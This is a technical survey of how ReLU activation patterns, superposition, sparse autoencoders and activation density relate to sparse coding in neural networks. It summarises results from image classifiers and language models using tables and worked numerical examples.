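Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove a theorem connecting the kernel to learning in an idealised network, where the gates are fixed in advance, training changes only the weights, and the initial weights are random and independent of the gates. As the layers become infinitely wide, the neural path kernel determines, up to a constant, how a training step on one example changes the output for another. Training on one input therefore strongly affects the output for another input that shares many paths with it. In an ordinary ReLU network, the same weights set both the gates and the path values,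 so the theorem does not apply directly.

A test of the idea on finite networks used one network to produce the gates and a second, with its own weights, to compute the output. It compared random gates, gates copied from a trained ReLU network, and an ordinary ReLU network. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and SGD and Adam are two training algorithms.

| Network and dataset | Random gates | Copied gates, new weights | Ordinary ReLU network |
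|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, Adam | 96.02% | 97.82% | 98.14% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, SGD | 58.92% | 63.06% | 67.02% |
| Convolutional with average pooling, CIFAR-10, Adam | 67.09% | 79.68% | 80.32% |

In the last row, new weights on copied gates close about 95% of the gap between random gates and the full network. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the useful information is in the gates. In the second row, however, copied gates close only about half the gap, so this conclusion depends on the architecture and the training method.

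Random gates also do well in every row of the table. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proposed in 2019 that ReLU networks work mainly because training adjusts the linear part, not the gates, and tested this on simple images using networks with a single hidden layer. The table partly supports their proposal, since untrained gates achieve most of the accuracy and learning the gates adds between 2 and 13 points.

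### How many patterns occur

Three units have eight possible patterns, but only six occur in the small network above. Each unit's z is zero along a line, and the three lines cut the plane into six wedges, so no input produces 010 or 101. In deep networks, the maximum number of patterns grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, asked how many a typical network has.

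Their argument is easiest to follow along a straight line through the input space. The pattern changes only where some unit switches on or off. For the line to cross far more patterns than there are units, many units must switch repeatedly, so their z must swing back and forth across zero. Random weights rarely produce such swings, and gradient descent seems to have difficulty learning them. Under conditions on the gradients and biases, Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number of patterns per unit of volume is at most

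(T × number of units)ⁿ / n!

where n is the number of inputs and T is a constant. Depth does not appear in the formula. A related heuristic argument gives the same expression without T for the total number.

For a network with three layers of 32 units, this predicts about 96 patterns along a line and 96²/2 = 4,608 in a plane. The counts started close to these values and stayed within a small constant factor of them during training. This held even when Hanin and Rolnick randomised the labels of MNIST images or points in a plane, so that the network had to memorise the labels and would have benefited from more patterns.

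The result that there are "few" patterns means only that low-dimensional slices of the input space are simple. Each image in a dataset could still have its own pattern. MNIST images have 784 pixels, more than the network has units, so the bound is 2⁹⁶, which allows every conceivable pattern. With weights in general position, the 32 units of the first layer alone produce all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) of their patterns somewhere in the input space. If patterns carry information about class, it probably lies in partial overlap rather than in identical patterns.

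The theorem also excludes networks with shared weights, and so convolutional ones, although Hanin and Rolnick expect similar results for them.

### Reading the class from the pattern

Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* that a trained network is a collection of linear subnetworks, and that similar inputs activate similar subnetworks. For each image, they recorded which units in the penultimate layer were on as a bit string, ignoring the size of the outputs. They then classified each test image by a vote among the training images with the most similar bit strings. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, this nearest-neighbour method made 158 errors, compared with 161 for the ReLU network's own output.

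| Dataset | Type of unit | Error, network's output | Error, nearest neighbours on bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU | 1.61% | 1.58% |
| MNIST | Maxout | 1.16% | 1.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Maxout | 9.94% | 11.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | Maxout | 34.49% | 43.63% |
| ImageNet, top five guesses | ReLU | 13.5% | 20.38% |

A maxout block outputs the largest of several z values, so its bits record which value was largest in each block, not which units are above zero. The block size fixes the density of this code. The CIFAR results therefore support switching in general more than they support a claim about ReLUs.

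The gap of 9 points on CIFAR-100 has several causes. Nearest neighbours had an error of 37.54% on the blocks' full outputs and 41.37% on the z values before the maximum. Discarding the sizes of those values added only the last 2.26 points, and the same step added 1.25 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a weaker network with an error of 19.2% had an error of 29.2% on bits, so the better network also had the more useful patterns.

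In a two-dimensional map of the MNIST patterns, test images from the trained ReLU network formed ten clusters, one per digit, and some misclassified images lay in the wrong digit's cluster. Patterns from the same layer of an untrained network showed no visible class structure, though the first layer showed some even before training. Most of the sorting happened early in training. At first, a unit switched state for up to about 20% of the images on average between successive passes through the training data. After about three passes, it switched for fewer than 5%.

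Predicting the label from the pattern alone goes further than the piecewise-linear account requires. In that account, the pattern selects a linear function, which is then applied to the input, so the label could depend on both the pattern and the input. If the pattern alone predicts the label, the choice of function already determines most of the classification. But a nearest-neighbour vote relies on a large store of labelled images that the network itself doesn't use, so it shows that the pattern contains information about the label without showing that later layers use it.

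### Removing the sizes inside the network

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*. In experiments from 2020, they replaced the activations of one layer in a trained network with ones and zeros, rescaled them by a constant, and ran the later layers unchanged. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed close to the original when they did this in the last convolutional layer, but fell when they did it in the middle layers. Results on MNIST were similar, except that accuracy was also good when they replaced the first layer's activations. In VGG-16 on ImageNet, accuracy fluctuated from layer to layer, but the network still kept much of it when they replaced the last layer's activations.

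In the small networks, accuracy after replacement tended to be higher in layers where fewer units were on. Perhaps the identity of the active units is more informative when there are few of them, but depth and density vary together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Jung and colleagues also replaced each activation with the number of active paths leading to that unit. On MNIST, path counts preserved more accuracy than on/off values. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they did no better, and in some layers they did worse. The counts in those networks had almost no correlation with z, which is unsurprising because paths with positive and negative weights can cancel in the path sum.

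*The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the nearest-neighbour test to residual networks, vision transformers and smooth activation functions. The test records whether each unit's output is positive, which for a ReLU gives the activation pattern. Narrow or shallow networks were much more accurate than nearest-neighbour classification on their patterns. Once networks were wide and deep enough, classification from the last layer's pattern came within 3 points of the network's accuracy. The two accuracies were close across 540 large models trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

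They then changed the signs and sizes separately. Flipping 20% of the signs in every layer reduced accuracy to about chance. When they replaced every size with a random number but restored the original signs in each layer, residual networks had 93 to 95% accuracy, but plain feedforward ReLU networks lost about 36 points.

The comparison is biased towards the signs. A flipped ReLU outputs a negative number, which a normal ReLU never does, so some of the collapse may come from giving later layers values they never received in training. In the other test, restoring the signs makes a feedforward network's answer depend on the input only through the last layer's pattern. The high scores show that this pattern is enough to find the label, but not that the network could have computed the pattern without the sizes. Göring and colleagues also make this second point.

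In a further experiment, they added a training penalty that pushed the patterns of same-class images apart. Networks with smooth units still fitted over 97% of the training images of house numbers, but their accuracy on new images fell to around 40% in one example. ReLU networks also generalised much worse. The penalty may have affected other properties too, but the result suggests that these classifiers need shared patterns to generalise. All this evidence comes from small image datasets.

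Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, found switch-like units in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model uses GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLUs, and Balogh counts a unit as on if its output exceeds 0.1. In the last layer, seven units are on for most tokens (words or pieces of words). An eighth unit is on for 94.7% of tokens when all seven are off, and for 0.5% when all seven are on. An untrained copy of the model did not have this structure.

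On/off values predicted whether a token needed strongly nonlinear processing about as well as the full values did, with 79.2% accuracy against 78.8%. They were worse at predicting how large a correction the layer would make, explaining 22% of the variance against 36%. Seven of these units are usually on and are most informative when they turn off, which illustrates why the switch view does not need low density.

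### When a switch is also a part detector

Defenders of the sparse-coding view can accept all of these results, because an active unit can both help select a linear map and identify an atom in the input. In the earlier layer with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 0.9, the input (0.6, 0.8) turns on only unit 3. This activation pattern selects a linear function and correctly identifies the atom that made the input. For orthonormal atoms, the exact sparse code is the output of a ReLU layer, so it is also piecewise linear.

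Wang and JaJa (2013), in *From Maxout to Channel-Out*, use the term "sparse pathway coding" for networks in which the choice of pathway carries information about the class. They found recurring strings of bits for individual CIFAR-10 classes. They distinguish sparse pathway coding from learning sparse features, because the network must also recognise the right pathway for a new input. Despite the similar name, it differs from sparse coding because it has no dictionary for reconstructing the input.

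Such a dictionary would distinguish the two views. If units detect parts, then multiplying each active unit's output by its own weights and adding the results should give something close to the layer's input. The weights have to serve as the dictionary because a separately trained decoder might recover the input whether or not the units detect parts, just as anyone who knows that z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 4 in the first example can solve for the input (3, 1).

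In the three-atom layer, adding the threshold back to unit 3's output gives its atom a weight of 1, which reconstructs (0.6, 0.8) exactly. For the input (1, 1), all three units are active, and the same correction gives weights of 1, 1 and 1.4. The weighted atoms add up to (1.84, 2.12), about twice the input, because the atoms overlap and their sum includes the same content more than once. The layer is piecewise linear in both cases, but its active set correctly lists the input's parts only in the first.

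The test also needs a baseline. In a very wide layer with random, normally distributed weights and no biases, about half the units are on, and the sum of their weight vectors, each multiplied by its unit's output, points in almost exactly the same direction as the input, even though no unit has learned to detect anything. Good reconstruction therefore supports the sparse-coding view only if it uses few units and beats a random layer of the same density. Srivastava, Jung, Göring and their colleagues judged patterns mainly by how well they predict labels, and good label prediction would be expected under both views.

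## The view that the sparse code lies in directions, not in single units

Many researchers who study the inside of networks look for the sparse code in directions in activation space rather than in single units. Each direction stands for a feature, which is a property of the input such as fur or printed text, and only a few features are present at a time.

### Three features in two units

This view took its current form from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of feature values x into fewer hidden units and then recover it:

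h = Wx, output = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. To recover the features, the network takes the inner product of h with each direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The hidden units are linear, so they can be negative.

Suppose there are two hidden units and three features: wheels with direction (1, 0), fur with (0.28, 0.96) and text with (−0.6, −0.8). These numbers are invented, and every bias is −0.3.

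| Features present | Hidden units | Inner products (wheels, fur, text) | Output (wheels, fur, text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 1, 0 | 1, 0.28, −0.6 | 0.7, 0, 0 |
| Fur | 0.28, 0.96 | 0.28, 1, −0.94 | 0, 0.7, 0 |
| Text | −0.6, −0.8 | −0.6, −0.94, 1 | 0, 0, 0.7 |
| Wheels and fur | 1.28, 0.96 | 1.28, 1.28, −1.54 | 0.98, 0.98, 0 |
| Fur and text | −0.32, 0.16 | −0.32, 0.06, 0.06 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only wheels are present, the inner product with the direction for fur is still 0.28. The bias pushes this interference below zero, and the ReLU removes it. The interference with text is already negative, so the ReLU would remove it even without a bias. The bias also lowers the output for each feature that is present from 1 to 0.7.

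The directions for fur and text are nearly opposite, so when both features are present they almost cancel and neither shows up in the output. Storing features this way, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition, is therefore useful only if conflicting features rarely occur together.

For inputs with one feature at full strength, they write the training loss as

Σ Iᵢ(1 − max(0, ‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ max(0, wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

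where I is a feature's importance and the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first sum penalises features that come out too weak or too strong, and the second penalises interference that survives the ReLU. In the example, lengthening the directions for wheels and fur to a squared length of 1.39, lowering their biases to −0.39 and setting the bias for text to zero brings both sums to zero. The fix works only at full strength, because wheels at half strength would come out as 0.31.

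Networks learned such arrangements through training alone. Trained on dense data with five features, a network with two hidden units represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, networks never stored more features than they had units.

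These experiments prove that superposition can occur, but only in tiny networks whose features the experimenters built in. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which results generalise to real networks. Four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

In the example, the first hidden unit is 1 for wheels, 0.28 for fur and −0.6 for text. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated features polysemantic. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a pigeonhole argument to show that some units must be polysemantic when there are more features than units. It also gives an example from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language models. The embedding of "tie" is a mixture of directions, the most important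 of which are close to words for clothing and for competition records.

In a layer of two ReLU units with the earlier atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) as feature directions, different combinations of features can produce the same active set. Feature 3 alone turns on both units, and so do features 1 and 2 together. Only the sizes of the outputs (0.6 and 0.8 for feature 3, 1 and 1 for features 1 and 2) distinguish the two cases. Density is also misleading, since a single feature can turn on the whole layer.

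However, polysemantic units don't prove superposition. If two feature directions are at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the axes of two units, both units respond to both features, even though each feature has its own dimension. For this reason, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition by the directions instead of the units. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder of a specified kind must be able to recover every feature to within a specified error.

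How well sparse features can be recovered from shared dimensions depends heavily on the decoder. Two sparse features can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all of their variance, while the best linear decoder recovers at most half. For larger codes, a single linear decoder that handles every combination needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of features present at once. With sparse optimisation, such as basis pursuit, the required width grows in proportion to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor.

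The ReLU also gives a reason to expect some features to line up with units. In a purely linear layer, units have no special status, because rotating the activations and undoing the rotation in the next weights leaves the network's output unchanged. A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with a ReLU has a privileged basis, which encourages features to align with units but doesn't guarantee it.

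### Sparse autoencoders

To find the directions in a trained network, researchers usually train a second, small network on its activations. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector h into a longer, sparse vector z and then rebuilds h from it:

encoder: z = max(0, W_e h + b_e)

decoder: rebuilt h = W_d z + b_d

loss = ‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The columns of W_d are the atoms of a learned dictionary, and z holds their weights. There are usually many more atoms than units. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

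The encoder is a single thresholding step, with the same formula as one layer of Papyan and colleagues' forward pass. But an autoencoder, unlike a classifier, learns to reconstruct its input. The directions view thus uses a separate model to apply the mathematics of sparse coding to the network's activations, without assuming that the network's own ReLUs carry out the pursuit.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a single step also has a limit that better training can't remove. The wheels example shows how the proof works. Suppose an encoder without biases has to recover all three features exactly from two units. Going from three features to two units and back to three numbers amounts to multiplying by a 3 × 3 matrix and then applying a ReLU.

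1. For wheels alone, the matrix must give 1 for wheels and zero or less for fur and text. The same goes for each of the other features.
2. For wheels and fur together, the matrix adds the two separate results, and the total for wheels must still be 1. Fur must therefore contribute exactly zero to wheels.
3. Repeating this for every pair leaves only the identity matrix, which has rank 3. A matrix that passes through two units has rank 2 at most, so no such encoder exists.

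O'Neill and colleagues add that the result also holds with biases. A full pursuit does not have this restriction. The one-step output missed both features for the hidden activations (−0.32, 0.16), which equal fur plus text. No other non-negative mixture of at most two features produces these activations.

The theorem requires exact recovery of every possible code, so an encoder may still do well on typical inputs. On artificial data with 16 features, 3 of them active, in 8 dimensions, iterative sparse coding matched the true weights over 10% better than the autoencoder. The difference between a learned encoder's codes and the best available ones is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

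Better inference didn't always give clearer features in a real network. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 and had a language model describe each feature and predict where it would be active. The median prediction score was about 0.6 for both the autoencoder and iterative sparse coding, and 0.83 for an autoencoder with an extra encoder layer. They suspect that poor training lowered sparse coding's score.

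### The argument from superposition to sparse codes

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas into a three-step argument that sparse coding should recover meaningful features from a network.

The first step of the argument assumes that hidden variables, such as whether an elephant is present, generate each image through some complicated process. Reizinger and others (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, if a network with a linear classifier on top reaches the lowest possible classification loss, its activations are a linear function of the hidden variables. Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with a vision transformer, whose activations for a picture of an elephant plus those for a pink ball come close to its activations for a picture of both. In ten further examples, the summed activations matched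 those for the combined picture better than a baseline did (p < 10⁻⁵), whereas adding the pixels gave no such advantage.

If the activations are a linear mixture of sparse variables, compressed sensing can undo the mixing. This branch of mathematics recovers sparse signals from few measurements. With N variables, of which at most K are active, the number of units needed is roughly

M > K log(N/K)

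up to a constant factor. For 100,000 features with 20 active at once, the right-hand side is about 170. Compressed sensing assumes a known mixing matrix, so for a real network sparse coding must learn the dictionary as well.

The third step is to check the result. Nobody knows a real network's true features, so Klindt and colleagues assume that true features are easier for people to understand than mixtures of them. In one test, people pick the odd word out of a list such as "one, two, three, elephant", where the other words all activate the same feature. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which people's accuracy rose from 57% with raw word embeddings to 71% with sparse codes of those embeddings.

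The first two steps don't quite fit together. The linearity theorem assumes as many hidden variables as units, while superposition requires more variables than units. The theorem also assumes dense variables on a sphere, while compressed sensing needs sparse ones. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches. They also note that sums lose information about which properties belong together: "blue triangle and red square" has the same sum as "blue square and red triangle". The argument is therefore only partly proven, and much of its support for real networks depends on the interpretability scores in the third step.

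### Random networks and random directions

Those scores are weak evidence. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. When each word received fresh random noise as its embedding, scores dropped to near chance.

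In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they mostly kept responding to one or a few. Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already have a sparse, superposed structure that random layers preserve or even amplify. If so, sparse directions in activations would be real but would not be evidence of anything the network had learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In their closest baseline, every atom had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, the restricted autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones:

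| Measure | Ordinary | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restriction still leaves atoms plenty of room to learn. A unit-length atom with cosine similarity 0.8 to its start can have a component of 0.6 in any direction orthogonal to that start. When atoms were completely frozen, reconstruction fell to 0.58 in one comparison.

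Results on artificial data are harder to dismiss because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct the data well without finding the right dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a verdict on autoencoders, and the results don't show that the features themselves are absent.

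### Dependence on seed and size

If a network had one true list of features, autoencoders trained on it from different random starting weights should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features matched between two runs on Llama 3 8B with dictionaries of 131,000 features. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% matched, and across nine runs, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Agreement fell as dictionaries grew. Autoencoders with ReLUs and a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones, so some of the disagreement comes from the method.

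Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time. Most features came back in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing stable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mainly responded to punctuation, capitals and fragments of words. They differed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same region of activation space.

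The percentages overstate the disagreement between the two results, because the models and dictionary sizes differ, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match. But if only a region is reproducible, there is no unique list of directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite a finding by Leask and others that features change with dictionary size. The number of active features then depends partly on the autoencoder used.

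### Sparse circuits made of units

Single units have done better than many researchers expected. Each layer of a language model contains a small feedforward network, the MLP, whose units apply a nonlinearity before a final matrix mixes their outputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons of single units with autoencoders used the values after this mixing, where no privileged basis remains.

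They looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that select between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice, replaced the values of all units outside the top group with their averages, and measured how much of the model's original preference remained. Using the units' values before mixing, rather than after, made the necessary group about 100 times smaller. With a better ranking method, about 200 units preserved nearly all of the preference, matching the autoencoder features in size and accuracy.

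In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 important units, Arora and colleagues picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" unit changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

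This is good evidence that units can be useful for explaining a computation. But as with pruning pathways, the size of a circuit does not measure density. The result also doesn't show that each unit has one meaning, because the same unit could do something else in another task.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 published transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. Many transcoder features closely matched a single unit in both their input and output directions. These "neuron features" were a minority of each dictionary but typically accounted for around half or more of all feature activations in late layers. In early layers they were often rare.

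Neuron features were also more reproducible than the rest. In a transcoder of 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared with another seed, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, but the support is weaker in their largest dictionary, which had a million features. There, neuron features made up only 10,500 of the 22,000 that reappeared.

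At their highest activations, units were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but over their full range the units responded to several unrelated things. Units also missed rare, specific concepts. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, while units almost never did. Directions therefore seem necessary for fine detail, even if many of the most active features lie along single units.

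### Units shared by unrelated classes

Suppose a unit in an image classifier is active for both cats and lorries. If units stand for parts, the two kinds of picture should share a part, perhaps a dark, rounded edge. The pictures that activate the unit most strongly in each class should show that part, and painting it out should turn the unit off. If the network is retrained, a different unit may respond to the part, but it should still do so in both classes.

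If the code lies in directions, two classes can share an active unit without having a part in common. A feature of cats and a feature of lorries may both include the same unit, and the network can tell them apart by the rest of the pattern. Superposition then normally produces some overlap between unrelated classes, and which classes share units should vary more from one training run to the next than if the code lay in single units.

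Shabalin and Piotrowski's findings suggest that the same unit could have one clear meaning at high activations and several at low ones. If so, the overlap in active units between classes should shrink when the cut-off for counting a unit as active rises above zero. They studied language models with gated units, which multiply two signals together, so image classifiers with ReLUs would need to be measured separately.

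Interventions would be a stronger test than descriptions of what activates a unit. One experiment would remove the shared unit and, separately, the proposed cat direction across all units. If the unit carries two features in superposition, removing it should harm recognition of both classes, while removing the cat direction should harm mainly recognition of cats. If the unit detects a part common to both classes, a direction that captures this part should align with the unit, and removing either should have much the same effect on both classes. The comparison would need several training runs and random directions as a control. It would be most convincing in a network trained on artificial images with known features, because in an ordinary network a failure could also mean that the autoencoder had found the wrong direction.

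## How few units are active for one input

### Density before training

An untrained layer is the obvious baseline for judging whether a density is low. With random weights and no biases, about half the units are active, and in a layer of 1,000 units the density is usually between 47% and 53%. This also holds in deeper layers, because it requires only that the weights be distributed symmetrically around zero. Finding 50% zeros is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything.

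Biases shift this baseline even when the weights are random. If z would otherwise follow a standard normal distribution, a bias of −1 lowers the density to 16% and a bias of −2 lowers it to 2.3%.

### The 2011 measurements

Glorot and colleagues measured how often hidden units output zero in fully connected networks, most of which had three hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Their datasets included NISTP, which contains distorted handwritten characters, and NORB, which contains photographs of toys on cluttered backgrounds.

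| Dataset | Average share of zeros | Density |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83.4% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.0% | 28.0% |
| NISTP | 68.0% | 32.0% |
| NORB | 73.8% | 26.2% |

All four densities are well below one half, but this sparsity did not come from learning to classify alone, because the training objective also penalized the size of the activations. To see how much sparsity a network can tolerate, Glorot and colleagues trained 200 networks on MNIST with penalties of different strengths. Test error was similar for networks in which between 70% and almost 85% of activations were zero, and accuracy fell at higher sparsity.

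Even in the MNIST networks, the share of active units was about four times the upper end of the 1 to 4% range cited for the brain. The comparison is loose because the brain figure is estimated from energy use, while a ReLU unit counts as active at any output above zero.

Their experiment on text gave a very different result. The task was to predict a restaurant's star rating from a review, using a list of which of 5,000 common words occurred in it. Only 0.6% of the input entries were non-zero. Yet in a network with one hidden layer, just 28.9% of the activations were zero, fewer than in an untrained layer, despite a penalty on activations. With three hidden layers, the share of zeros rose to 53.9% and the predictions improved. So using ReLUs with sparse inputs doesn't guarantee that few units are active.

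### Convolutional networks

A 2020 study borrowed a measure from recordings of neurons in primates. *Hierarchical Sparse Coding of Objects in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) applied the population sparseness index to AlexNet and VGG11, two image classifiers. For N units the index is

sparseness = (1 − (mean response)² / mean squared response) / (1 − 1/N)

If a fraction p of the units respond equally and the rest are silent, the index is about 1 − p. So it is near 0 when all units respond equally and near 1 when only a few respond.

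The study computed one index per layer for each of 1,000 object categories. The median was below 0.4, and no category scored above 0.6. The index tended to rise with depth, most sharply at the last convolutional layer, although it was slightly higher in the first layer than in the layers just after it.

With simple on/off units, an index of 0.4 would mean a density of about 60%. The responses were far from on/off, because the study averaged each channel over all its positions and then over the 50 images in a category. If a unit turns on for a random fifth of the images, the chance that its average over 50 images is exactly zero is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. The study then standardised each unit's responses across categories and rescaled them, which shifted any remaining zeros. A layer can reach an index of 0.2 with no zeros if the standard deviation of its responses is half their mean.

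The index therefore shows a trend with depth but can't be converted into a density. The trend probably holds for exact zeros too, since the study cites a 2014 count in which Agrawal and others found fewer non-zero units in deeper layers.

Training causes sparseness to rise with depth. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer made sparseness fall with depth instead, and shuffling only the biases removed the increase. In AlexNet, categories with a higher index were easier to classify, with a correlation of 0.69 in the second fully connected layer. This doesn't show that sparseness helps classification, because a category with a distinctive appearance might be both easier to recognise and more sparsely coded.

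### Transformers with ReLUs

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process text as a sequence of tokens. Researchers usually measure their density over the hidden units of the MLPs, and "one input" means one token or one image patch.

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known measurements. In T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 hidden units per MLP, density fell during training from about 50% to an average of 2.7%, or 83 units, although the training objective contained no penalty on activations. Density ranged from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. ViT-B/16, an image classifier that normally uses GELUs, reached a density of 6.3% when trained with ReLUs, with almost no loss of accuracy. Densities on new data closely matched those on the training data.

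These figures are much closer to the estimate for the brain. However, when Li, You and colleagues widened T5's layers, the percentage of active units fell while their number rose. The guarantees of sparse-coding theory hold only when the number of active atoms is below a limit, so a wider layer may be further from meeting that condition even if a smaller percentage of its units is active.

On the pursuit view, density is low because natural inputs consist of a few parts. Li, You and colleagues tested explanations of this kind by training image classifiers on meaningless data. All layers still had densities below 10% when every label was random, and also when every image consisted of random pixels, which have no parts to detect. With random pixels, the first four layers were even sparser than with natural images. In a third test, the network never saw the same random image twice, so it could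 not memorise the training set. Some middle layers then had densities of nearly 10 to 20%, still far below one half.

They suggest that the early steps of training drive density down whatever the data. Suppose the network's output is Σ aᵢvᵢ, where the a's are the activations of the last hidden layer and the v's are output weights. At the start, the v's are random, average zero, and are unrelated to each other and to the correct answer y. The expected squared error is then

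½‖y‖² + ½ Σ aᵢ² × (average squared length of vᵢ)

Before the output weights have begun to fit the labels, an active unit only adds noise to the output, so lowering any positive activation reduces this error. Li, You and colleagues prove a similar result for the loss that classifiers normally use. The argument no longer applies once the weights begin to fit the labels, but in T5 the density continued to fall for some time before it levelled off. A low density in a transformer is therefore weak evidence that its inputs are sums of a few parts.

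### Smooth and gated activations

Almost no activations are exactly zero in most current language models. *Spark Transformer* notes that these models no longer use the ReLU and that efforts to restore sparsity often reduce quality or complicate training. Many use the SiLU, which multiplies z by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z. Its output is about −0.27 at z = −1 and −0.03 at z = −5, so it is small for very negative z but exactly zero only at z = 0. The MLPs also usually multiply the activation function's output by a second weighted sum, which is called gating.

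*Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze and colleagues, 2025) compared ReLUs and SiLUs in language models with 1.5 billion parameters. With ReLUs, 94.8% of the activations were exactly zero, compared with 0.0002% with SiLUs. The SiLU model predicted text slightly better. A model trained with SiLUs and switched to ReLUs for the last 5% of the training steps had 79.9% zeros.

In gated models with ReLUs, a small penalty greatly reduces the number of active units. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size with 5,632 hidden units per MLP. Without a penalty, an average of 911 units (16%) were active per token. A mild penalty reduced this to fewer than 30 units, or about 0.5%, while average accuracy on seven tasks fell only from 46.4% to 46.2%. Performance began to drop when fewer than 0.5% of units were active.

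The number of active units varied widely between tokens. In the penalised model, the token that activated the most units in a layer often activated more than ten times as many as the average token. Fragments of web addresses, which usually have predictable continuations, activated the fewest units. Words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most, as did the first few tokens of a text.

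Some designers now fix the number of active units in advance. *Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations* describes models that use squared ReLUs and keep only the K largest activations. Because the designers choose K, the density of these models is not evidence of how sparse networks become through training alone.

### What counts as active

For smooth activations, the density depends on a cut-off. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) keep the largest values until their absolute sizes add up to a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. If a layer's values are 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 10. Keeping 80% of it leaves two values, a density of 33%, while keeping 95% leaves four, a density of 67%. Counting every non-zero value gives a density of 100%.

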